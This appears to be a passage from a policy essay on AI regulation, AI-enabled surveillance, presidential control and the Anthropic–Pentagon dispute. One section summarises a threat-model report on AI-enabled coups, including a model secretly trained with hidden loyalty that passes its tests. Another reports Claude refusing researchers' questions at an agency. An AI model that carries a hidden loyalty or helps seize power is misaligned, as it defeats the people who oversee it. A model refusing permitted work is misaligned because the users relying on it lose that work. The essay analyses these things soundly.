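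A size threshold still leaves two problems. A startup that crosses it takes on the full cost of compliance just as it becomes a serious competitor, unless the law phases the duties in. Exempting small developers also leaves open how to regulate open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Safety advocates worry about these models because users can remove their safeguards. But a rule that held developers responsible for every later copy would in effect forbid developers of any size to publish weights. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks.

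Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But a restaurant is much cheaper to open than a frontier laboratory. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so losing even one competitor to the cost of compliance would matter.

### Who lobbies for what

Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, according to Politico figures in tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*. OpenAI, Meta and Google spent more. Technology companies had also put over $100 million into political committees that favour industry-friendly AI policies. Lobbying and election spending are different, and these figures are more than a year old, but they suggest that the industry is not united in asking for rules.

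Supporters of regulation have money too. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) says that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. It also attacks the ties between evaluators and Anthropic's investors, which a later section examines.

Stigler's reasoning also applies to an industry that wants to be left alone. If rules would cost a few companies billions, and having no rules exposes everyone else to a small risk, the companies will organise and the public mostly won't. A lack of rules can therefore also result from capture. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* directs the charge of capture at Sacks, who made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. His fund put $22 million into an AI startup in July 2025, while he was advising the White House, though he says that he and the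 fund have sold most of their AI and cryptocurrency holdings.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's motive is commercial. The journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), even Sacks conceded in March 2026 that they might have ideological reasons.

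Even a selfish motive wouldn't make the proposal wrong. Economists speak of "bootleggers and Baptists", who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the first for profit and the second on principle. We can't judge the ban by the bootleggers' profits, but those profits are a reason to check the law for provisions like the Texas truck limit, which burden a competitor without making anyone safer. A waiting period passes this test fairly well, because it applies to Anthropic as soon as it applies to anyone else.

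### Two kinds of mistake

An honest regulator can still block a safe model or permit a dangerous one by mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers submit 100 models, one of which is dangerous and would do $100 billion of damage if released. Blocking a safe model costs $2 billion in lost benefits. An accurate regulator blocks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, while an inaccurate one blocks 60% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. A slow regulator also delays every model, which costs $1 billion per model. The table shows the average losses in billions of dollars.

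| Regulator | Damage from dangerous models | Safe models blocked | Waiting | Total | Total if the damage is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accurate and quick | 10 | 19.8 | 0 | 29.8 | 119.8 |
| Accurate but slow | 10 | 19.8 | 100 | 129.8 | 219.8 |
| Inaccurate but quick | 40 | 79.2 | 0 | 119.2 | 479.2 |

With $100 billion at stake, a slow or inaccurate regulator is worse than none, which is Sacks's argument about queues. With $1 trillion at stake, even the inaccurate regulator more than halves the losses. So people who disagree about how bad an accident could be will disagree about whether a slow or inaccurate regulator is worth having, even if they agree about how slow or inaccurate it would be. Even the accurate regulator blocks about ten safe models for every dangerous one, because safe models are much more common, so a regulator that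 wrongly blocks many models may still be doing its job.

Officials are more likely to be blamed for approving a model that causes a disaster than for blocking one that would have helped people, because those people may never hear of it. This makes officials too cautious. Pressure from industry, or fear of losing ground to China, pushes them toward less caution.

The June shutdown that Rasser describes shows some of a block's side effects. On 12 June the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Partly because of the shutdown, the British government began to assess what losing access to frontier models would cost its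 economy.

Senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Appeals would help correct wrongful blocks but not wrongful approvals, because a company whose model has been approved has no reason to sue.

### The comparison with drugs

American drug regulators have made both kinds of mistake for long enough that researchers can measure some of them. Their most famous success came in the early 1960s, when Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, held up the approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, mostly in other countries. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In a 1973 study of that law, Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from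 about 40 a year to about 16, and concluded that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. New drugs became rarer in some other countries too, so the law may not explain the whole fall.

The comparison supports Sacks in one respect, since a year's delay matters more for AI than for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades. If a developer produces a new generation every 120 days, a model that waits a year for approval is three generations behind when it reaches the public.

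The comparison with drugs fails in other respects. Researchers can count how many patients recover in a drug trial, but safety tests of AI models are often inconclusive, so an AI regulator would probably wrongly approve and wrongly block products more often than a drug regulator does. Drugs mostly harm the people who take them, whereas an AI agent can attack a company that never used it. Nobody can recall copied model weights the way a manufacturer recalls a drug. These last two differences make a wrongful approval worse for AI than for drugs. But blocking a new model often does less harm than blocking a new drug, because customers can keep using the previous model, while a patient may have no other treatment.

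### What a delay would concede to China

Sacks argues that if American companies paused all development, Chinese companies would "race ahead". The harm from a delay depends on the size of the American lead and on what the rule delays. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind. If he is right, a six-week delay, like the one Anthropic imposed on its next training run, would erase between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. If the gap is only a few weeks, as a narrow reading of the public rankings would suggest, the same delay would erase all of it.

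A rule that delays only a model's public release sets a company back less than one that requires approval before training or a waiting period, which slows the research itself. The company loses sales, and Chinese competitors may win some of its customers, but its researchers can keep using the model to build the next one.

Kahn replies that some of China's AI laws are stricter than those in the United States, including its rules on identifying AI-generated content. But a labelling rule barely slows the training of a frontier model, so Kahn's reply does little to answer Sacks. A delay would concede much less to China if China accepted comparable limits on training.

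## How AI lowers the cost of surveillance and obedience

Some opponents of regulation are more afraid of a government that becomes very good at watching its citizens and getting its orders carried out than of a regulator that does its job badly through capture, delay or error.

States already hold tax, travel and immigration records, and they can buy or demand much of the data that banks, phone companies and apps collect. But they have lacked the staff to read it all. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that AI removes this limit. Software could watch every camera, compare every transaction and read every message.

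### The price of watching every camera

Patel supports the argument with an estimate from March 2026 of what it would cost to have an AI model look at the pictures from every security camera in the United States. It takes four steps:

1. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one frame every ten seconds makes 3.15 million frames per camera.
2. Each frame takes about 1,000 tokens, the small units into which a model divides text and images. That is 3.15 billion tokens per camera.
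3. For 100 million cameras, the total is 3.15 × 10^17 tokens.
4. At $0.10 per million tokens, the bill is $31.5 billion a year.

Patel's figure of about $30 billion is therefore right on his assumptions. If people did the job instead, with each watching 20 screens, it would take 5 million of them at any moment, which means employing 21 million on 40-hour weeks. At $50,000 each, their pay would exceed $1 trillion a year.

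Patel also assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year. The table compares that with a fivefold fall.

| Year | Annual cost if prices fall 10 times a year | Annual cost if prices fall 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion |
| 2027 | $3.2 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 2028 | $315 million | $1.3 billion |
| 2029 | $32 million | $252 million |
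| 2030 | $3.2 million | $50 million |

At the slower rate, the cost falls below $100 million just one year later. Either trend could stop, because chips and electricity will always cost something, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on which rate is right.

The estimate's omissions matter more. Patel counts only the tokens the model reads. If it also wrote a 50-token note about each frame, and writing cost four times as much per token as reading, the notes would add $6.3 billion at 2026 prices. Someone would also have to collect and store the pictures. Many cameras belong to shops, landlords and households, which would have to agree to share their footage, sell it or hand it over under an order. And if a note says only that a man in a red coat entered a building, the state needs face recognition or another record, such as his phone's location, to identify him.

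The largest omission is probably the cost of the people who respond to alerts. If each of the 100 million cameras produced one alert a day and an official spent one minute on each, the work would occupy about 208,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day and cost more than $10 billion a year. From 2027 on, that would be more than the cost of the model at either rate in the table, and lower token prices would not reduce it.

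But a government can frighten its critics by watching only some of its cameras. By Patel's figures, watching one camera costs about 86 cents a day, so watching 10,000 cameras around a protest for a day costs $8,640. A city police force could afford that now, which makes selective surveillance a nearer danger than national coverage.

Police have already been quick to adopt a cheap surveillance method. Geofence warrants demand data on every phone near a crime scene. Google received 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In Jacobs's *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*, computer scientist Jason Hong says police may be inclined to use tracking all the time when its cost drops dramatically.

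### Errors in a search of everyone

Even a very accurate search of a whole population produces many false alarms. Suppose a government screens 300 million people for 1,000 real targets. If the system finds every target and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, that is about 300,000 false alarms.

It then flags 299,999 innocent people along with the 1,000 targets, so a person on the list has about a 1 in 301 chance of being a real target. For half the list to be real targets, the false-alarm rate would have to be 300 times lower, or about 1 in 300,000.

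A second test with the same error rate would leave only about 300 innocent people on the list if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But a second system that uses the same outdated address or poor photograph will often repeat the mistake. Checking the list by hand, at ten hours a person, would take 1,500 investigators a full year.

Mass surveillance can be dangerous even when it is inaccurate. Inaccuracy makes it useless only to a government that wants to find the 1,000 targets and minds troubling the other 300,000 people. An official who wants to discourage protest may not care that most of the list is wrong, since innocent people who fear being flagged will also stay at home. An inaccurate system can also give officers an excuse to stop someone they already wanted to stop.

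### What American law lets the government collect

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant from a judge. These protections apply only if what the police did counts as a search. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose them for information they give to a company.

The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned a customer's cheques and deposit slips at his bank, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) concerned the numbers someone dialled on a landline. In each case the Court reasoned that the customer had voluntarily given the information to the company and taken the risk that it would reach the government.

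Patel writes that Americans have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with a third party. This was too broad even in March. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court had held that the police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's location records from his phone company. It noted that following someone for a long time used to be difficult and expensive, so the police rarely did it, and people reasonably expected that nobody was recording all their movements. Like Patel, the Court recognized that expense had protected people's privacy, and it did not want a new technology to remove that protection.

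The U.S. Supreme Court went further on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, which arose from the robbery of a credit union in Virginia. Police used a geofence warrant to make Google hand over data on the phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. They narrowed 19 devices to three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Google's service could place a phone within 20 metres and recorded its position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*.

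The justices held, by six votes to three, that obtaining this data was a search, even though it covered only two hours. They refused to apply the third-party doctrine because location data is revealing and because people don't really share it by doing ordinary things on their phones. The majority wrote that unlimited access to it would give the government "a virtual panopticon", a reference to a prison designed so that a guard can watch every cell.

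Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changes. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think the Court has discarded the third-party doctrine for digital services of this kind, while Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision mainly a modest extension of *Carpenter*. The Court distinguished the cases on bank records and dialled numbers but did not overrule them, and it left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Police can still search without a warrant in some emergencies.

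*Chatrie* is least clear about Patel's example. The majority distinguished phone tracking from a 1983 case about a car on public roads, where the driver was in plain view. Most street cameras also record people in plain view. Laperruque and Ringrose doubt that courts will stop at this distinction, because it would protect someone inside a church but let the government track everyone who walks in and out. But no Supreme Court decision yet requires the police to get a warrant to run face recognition on a crowd.

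### Buying data and reinterpreting the law

An agency can also avoid asking a judge by buying personal information from data brokers, who often collect it from phone apps. *FBI admits buying Americans' location data and says it won't stop* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that on 18 March 2026 the director of the FBI confirmed to a Senate committee that the bureau buys location data, and he would not promise to stop. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon called this especially dangerous now that AI can comb through the data. The committee's chair, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, defended the purchases because the data is commercially available.

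Police learn as much about a person's visit to a clinic from a record they buy as from one they demand, which weakens Cotton's defence. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that *Chatrie* undermines the practice of buying data, although the Court didn't rule on it. They expect agencies to rely on other arguments, such as the claim by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that data tied to an advertising ID instead of a phone number raises no Fourth Amendment problem. However, people can often work out who owns such an ID.

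Few people will be able to test these arguments in court, because someone who doesn't know that an agency bought their data can't sue over it. Even *Chatrie* took seven years from warrant to decision. Some figures now exist for intelligence agencies, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on commercial data in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, points out that the report widened the transparency gap between intelligence agencies and other agencies, and wants Congress to make federal law enforcement disclose what it buys.

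A statute can also permit far more than its readers expected. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let the government collect records that were "relevant" to an investigation. Government lawyers argued in secret that Americans' telephone records were relevant in bulk, because some of them might prove useful in a later investigation, and a secret court agreed. The public learned of the bulk collection only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about it. A broad word such as "relevant" in an AI law would likewise offer little protection if officials could interpret it without anyone there to argue the other side.

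Even a clear ruling doesn't help if an agency ignores it. Hendrix (2026) reports in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* that a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases. The judge issued the list in a detention case, not a surveillance case, but warrant rules also depend on officers obeying judges.

### What American agencies already do

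Much of the documented use of AI for surveillance in the United States involves immigration enforcement. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, published an inventory of more than 200 uses of AI that it had deployed or was developing. The total had grown by almost 40% since July 2025.

Hendrix describes several of these tools. ELITE, from the software company Palantir, extracts addresses from government records, including those of the federal health department. It shows possible deportation targets on a map and gives each address a confidence score, which helps officers choose neighbourhoods to raid. Other tools sort and translate tips from the public, or predict which immigrants will miss their required check-ins. Techdirt's *404 Media Scores Leaked Document Detailing The Dozens Of Surveillance Tools* (2026) describes a leaked July list of dozens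 of surveillance tools available to ICE.

Since May 2025, officers have used the app Mobile Fortify to compare people's faces or fingerprints with government records. The Week's *ICE’s facial scanning is the tip of the surveillance iceberg* cites a lawsuit that alleges they had used it in the field more than 100,000 times. Búsqueda's *Reconocimiento facial e IA* reports that figure as the total for Illinois alone.

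ICE's face-scanning app misidentified one woman twice during a raid, although ICE has said that the app's results are definitive. The Independent's *ICE ramping up surveillance with face scans and data tracking* describes how agents near Minneapolis boxed in Luis Martinez's car, scanned his face and found no match. They let him go only after he proved his citizenship with his US passport, which he had started to carry for fear of such a stop.

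Some accounts come from people who were observing immigration agents. Nicole Cleland, a volunteer observer in Minnesota, told the New York Times that an agent she had never met called her by name and said he had face recognition. Emily Bells, of Minneapolis, testified that an agent shouted her name and home address at her. Her account doesn't show how the agent found her address, which could have come from her licence plate. Either way, an observer who hears her address from a masked officer has a reason to stay away next time.

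DHS says its technology helps catch murderers, traffickers and child sex offenders while respecting privacy and civil liberties. Officers need to identify people, and a good face match could spare a citizen a long detention. But the department's agencies disagree about supervision. Customs and Border Protection says the app is sufficiently monitored, while ICE says it is still developing its own protocols.

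This is good evidence that federal agencies use AI to identify people on the street, including citizens. Many of these tools start with a particular face, tip or neighbourhood, so their use is not evidence of the total surveillance that Patel describes. There is also little evidence here about whether the tools have reduced protest.

### Face recognition and protest in China

The best statistical evidence on that question is older and comes from China. In "AI-tocracy" (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied whether local governments bought face recognition in response to unrest, and whether it worked. They used news reports to identify 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, and examined nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

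Officials bought more face recognition technology, and more of the high-resolution cameras it needs, in the quarter after unrest in their area. This suggests that they bought the technology at least partly for political control.

It was harder to tell whether the purchases suppressed later protests, because places that buy more face recognition may already be more prone to unrest. The economists therefore looked at the weather, which affects whether people protest but which officials can't control. Weather that usually brought more unrest brought less of it in places that had already invested heavily in the technology. The economists also found that companies produced about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract, so the purchases helped the surveillance industry grow.

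The weather comparison makes the result more convincing, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of face recognition from the effect of other policing that came with it. The economists acknowledged they could not estimate the effect directly. Their data also comes from a one-party state and mostly predates AI models that can describe a scene in words. The study is reasonable evidence that surveillance can reduce protest where police are free to act on what they see, but weaker evidence about countries where courts and newspapers can object.

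### Orders that people can refuse

Once surveillance has found people, someone still has to arrest, prosecute and guard them, and rulers have always needed many others to do this work. Patel gives two examples of subordinates refusing. Guards at the Berlin Wall in 1989 did not shoot the crowds who wanted to cross. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a nuclear warning station, judged that a report of five American missiles was a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command.

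These cases are dramatic, and the one in Berlin resulted as much from confused orders as from conscience. Refusal is usually more ordinary, such as when an official asks for an instruction in writing, a lawyer delays, or a clerk calls a reporter.

The fewer people an illegal order needs, the more likely it is that nobody will refuse or expose it. If the order needs n people, and each independently has a probability r of refusing or exposing it, the chance that nobody does is (1 − r)ⁿ. According to *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), 20 people using Project Maven, the US military's AI system for analysing video, can do work that once took 2,000. The table uses this reduction, but its refusal rates are invented.

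| People needed | Nobody refuses, if each has a 1% chance of refusing | Nobody refuses, if each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | About 2 in a billion | 14% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |

A crowd gives less protection than the table shows. People copy one another, so their refusals are not independent, and a single refusal often stops nothing. Many past atrocities had thousands of participants. But a smaller group is easier to select for loyalty, which makes the last row worse than it looks.

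AI systems could refuse too, if their developers trained them to. But if one copy of a model accepts an order, thousands of other copies probably will as well, so whoever trained or last modified the model largely decides whether the whole workforce obeys. Patel wants AI systems to have a robust moral sense of their own, but admits that people disagree about what counts as virtue and what counts as misalignment. An AI that refuses to help round up dissidents might also refuse a lawful order from an elected government.

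Human refusal can also block good orders. In the 1950s, state officials in the American South refused to carry out court rulings against school segregation. But refusal causes delay, which gives courts, journalists and voters time to find out what is happening, and people lose that time when AI replaces the officials.

### One president and three million employees

Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, thinks this kind of delay has limited American presidents more than the Constitution has. A president formally heads an executive branch of nearly three million employees but cannot know what most of them are doing. Many of them can ignore, misread or slow down an instruction.

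His lecture describes several ways AI could change this. Constant AI-enabled attacks could lead to permanent use of emergency powers, which courts rarely restrain. Automated enforcement could catch every violation of a law. The government could flood the public with personalised messages, since the First Amendment doesn't restrict the government's own speech. In national security, systems that nobody can fully explain could make and carry out decisions in seconds, under official secrecy, before Congress heard of them.

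The fifth change is that AI could give a president more control within the government. Officials could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and posts, then have it check every memo and draft rule against the president's likely wishes, even on subjects the president had never considered, such as wetland permits. Rozenshtein points to an early step in 2025, when the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs. He adds that Meta could not have refused, because anyone can download the model.

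Sorting replies to an email is a much smaller task than controlling the government. A model of the president's wishes would make mistakes, and officials would learn to write memos that got favorable results from it. Rozenshtein says today's tools could do all this now or within a few years, but that seems too confident for the fifth change.

His point about enforcement holds even if the technology is much less capable. Legislators often set harsh penalties because they assume most violations will go unpunished. If a law sets a $500 fine and the police catch one violation in 50, the average penalty is $10 per violation. Catching every violation raises the average to $500, even though Congress has not changed the law. A government could also catch every violation and punish only its opponents, who would have no defence because they did break the law.

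Rozenshtein blames no single president for this, and notes that both parties like presidential power when they hold it. He doesn't oppose the government's use of AI, which he thinks could speed up service and reduce bias. He wants to keep some parts of the executive branch from acting as one, and asks whether the friction that reformers complain about protects people from tyranny.

### Coups without soldiers

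The president Rozenshtein describes stays within the law, or close to it. In "AI-Enabled Coups", an April 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what happens when a leader doesn't.

A coup normally depends on persuading enough soldiers and officials that it will succeed. If they stay at home, it fails. The Forethought report describes three ways in which very advanced AI could remove this obstacle:

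- A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone.
- Someone at an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into a model, which would pass its tests and serve them after the army had installed it.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack until they were strong enough to take over.

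These scenarios are hypothetical and assume AI more capable than people at a wide range of work. The first also needs machines that can do a soldier's job, because software alone cannot occupy a building. No country has come close to this. But if a government waited for an attempted coup before writing its rules, they would work only if the commander who attempted it obeyed them.

The second route starts inside a company, which is a reason for someone outside the company to inspect its models. The Forethought paper recommends more government oversight of frontier AI projects. It also recommends that governments set rules for their own use of AI and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty could not control all of those systems. People who fear a seizure of power by the state and people who fear one by a company can both support most of these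 measures.

### Does this count against regulating AI companies?

A state can do most of what this section describes without regulating AI developers. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in 2025 and 2026, yet DHS expanded its surveillance tools and the FBI bought location data. Both agencies acted as customers, so ICE would still have Mobile Fortify even if Congress rejected every bill on frontier AI.

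So the danger supports limiting the government's use of AI much more directly than it supports leaving companies alone. A law against the government buying location data without a warrant would reduce surveillance whether or not Anthropic needed a licence. Patel's position is close to this. He opposes a broad AI regulator, partly because he thinks its vague terms would invite abuse, but he calls for laws against particular destructive uses of AI and against the government's use of it for mass surveillance.

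Regulation could still make surveillance worse, for instance through the register of computing customers described earlier. An official with power over a company's licence might also press the company to stop refusing surveillance work.

Patel's own forecast weakens this last objection. He expects open-weight models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028 at the latest, whatever the leading companies refuse to do. If so, forcing one of those companies to cooperate would soon add little to the government's ability to watch people. The objection is stronger for abilities that only a few frontier systems have, such as those in the Forethought scenarios, because a company's refusal could deny the government something it could not get elsewhere. The government would have more reason to punish that refusal, and could use powers that Congress never wrote for AI.

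## Pressure on AI companies: the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for two purposes. The government responded by using or threatening to use laws that Congress wrote to deal with sabotage and wartime shortages. The case is the best evidence so far of how an American government may treat an AI company that defies it, and it happened without an AI regulator.

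### A contract with two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Dean Ball, who later drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Persuasion that the first contract for classified work dates from June of that year, under President Biden. The contract barred mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, which find, track and kill people with no human involved. The Trump administration expanded the contract to as much as $200 million in July 2025 and kept both restrictions.

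Most of what the public knows about the later negotiations comes from Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). According to her account, which the two sides mostly did not dispute, the restrictions were only contractual promises. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. The military could still use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

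In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on killing without human supervision and on surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

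Amodei's argument about surveillance explains why the word "lawful" mattered. Ball points out that the relevant national security laws don't count it as surveillance when the government analyses data it has bought. The government could therefore have kept a promise to obey the law and still done much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

### From a deadline to a blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

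Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude its products from military contracts on security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to keep factories supplying the Korean War, to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

These threats contradict each other, because together they imply that Anthropic is both too dangerous to buy from and too important to do without. Lin later took the contradiction as evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth chose the designation, so the courts did not have to decide whether the Defense Production Act lets a president override a company's terms of use.

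Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the military six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

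The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes. The department based it on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Agencies with no military role, including the Treasury and the housing finance regulator, quickly obeyed the president's order. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, although it made this estimate for a lawsuit.

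### One set of facts, two rulings

Anthropic went to two courts because officials had used two statutes to designate it a supply chain risk. In California, Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and one designation on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the government buys vital technology during a war, as the United States was then fighting Iran.

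The final rulings were also opposed.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose actions create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did officials skip required steps? | Yes, and it mattered | Yes, but it was harmless |
| Did officials retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
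| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin read § 3252 as a law about covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. By then the government had given up the main claim in Michael's memo, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. It also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with the company. The memo had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to distrust the company, which helped Lin conclude that officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

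The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a broader law, § 4713, from a 2018 act on supply chain security. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority read "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling. It said the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

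The majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations even if the company never touched a deployed copy. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California court record describes a similar episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic fixed the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought § 4713 also required malice.

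On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and it was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

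Both rulings were therefore in effect at the start of December. An injunction blocks the California designation and its accompanying measures, but the department can still exclude Claude from its contracts under § 4713. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

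### The case for the Pentagon

Patel condemns what the government did to Anthropic, but says he would probably have refused the contract too in Hegseth's place. He imagines a Democratic administration buying access to Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, while Musk reserves the right to cancel if he decides a war lacks Congress's approval. An army that depends on the network can't let a supplier switch it off during a war over a legal disagreement, even if the condition sounds reasonable.

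The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* similarly argues that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. Michael also says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. If that is accurate, a commander under attack might have to wait to reach an Anthropic executive.

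A model's training could be an even bigger problem for the military than the contract. In an emergency, an officer can break a contract and leave the legal dispute for later, but can't make a model do something it was trained to refuse.

The Pentagon's defenders also appeal to democracy. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argues that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. He wants elected leaders, not executives, to make those decisions.

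The argument about dependence is a good reason for the Defense Department to buy from another company. Ball says Claude was the only model of its kind available on classified systems in March, so the department did depend on Anthropic for a time. But Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the department was about to finish replacing Claude on those systems. Anthropic also could not shut down a copy it had already delivered. It could decline to supply a newer model, so the military was more exposed when it needed one.

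OpenAI's contracts also cast doubt on the claim that the department can't accept limits of this kind. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the contracts bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. This is OpenAI's own account, and the details may differ from what Anthropic wanted. In March, Ball described OpenAI's arrangement as relying more on technical safeguards than on contractual limits.

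The democratic argument shows that elected leaders should decide what the army does, but not that every company must help. *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026) points out that people in a democracy can normally refuse work they consider wrong. It also cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support letting AI companies restrict military use as to oppose it. Congress is elected too, and it could take the decision away from both Hegseth and Amodei by writing the two restrictions into law.

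### Will a state tolerate a private power this large?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks arguments about rights miss what governments are like. His reasoning, as Wiblin and Patel report it, has four steps:

1. Amodei compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons.
2. If he is right, a company that builds it is acquiring power that could rival the US military's.
3. No government will tolerate a rival of that kind inside its own borders.
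4. Anthropic must therefore accept a subordinate position, or the government will try to destroy it.

AI companies can't easily dismiss this argument, because it starts from their own warnings. The America First Policy Institute also cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of AI when it urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

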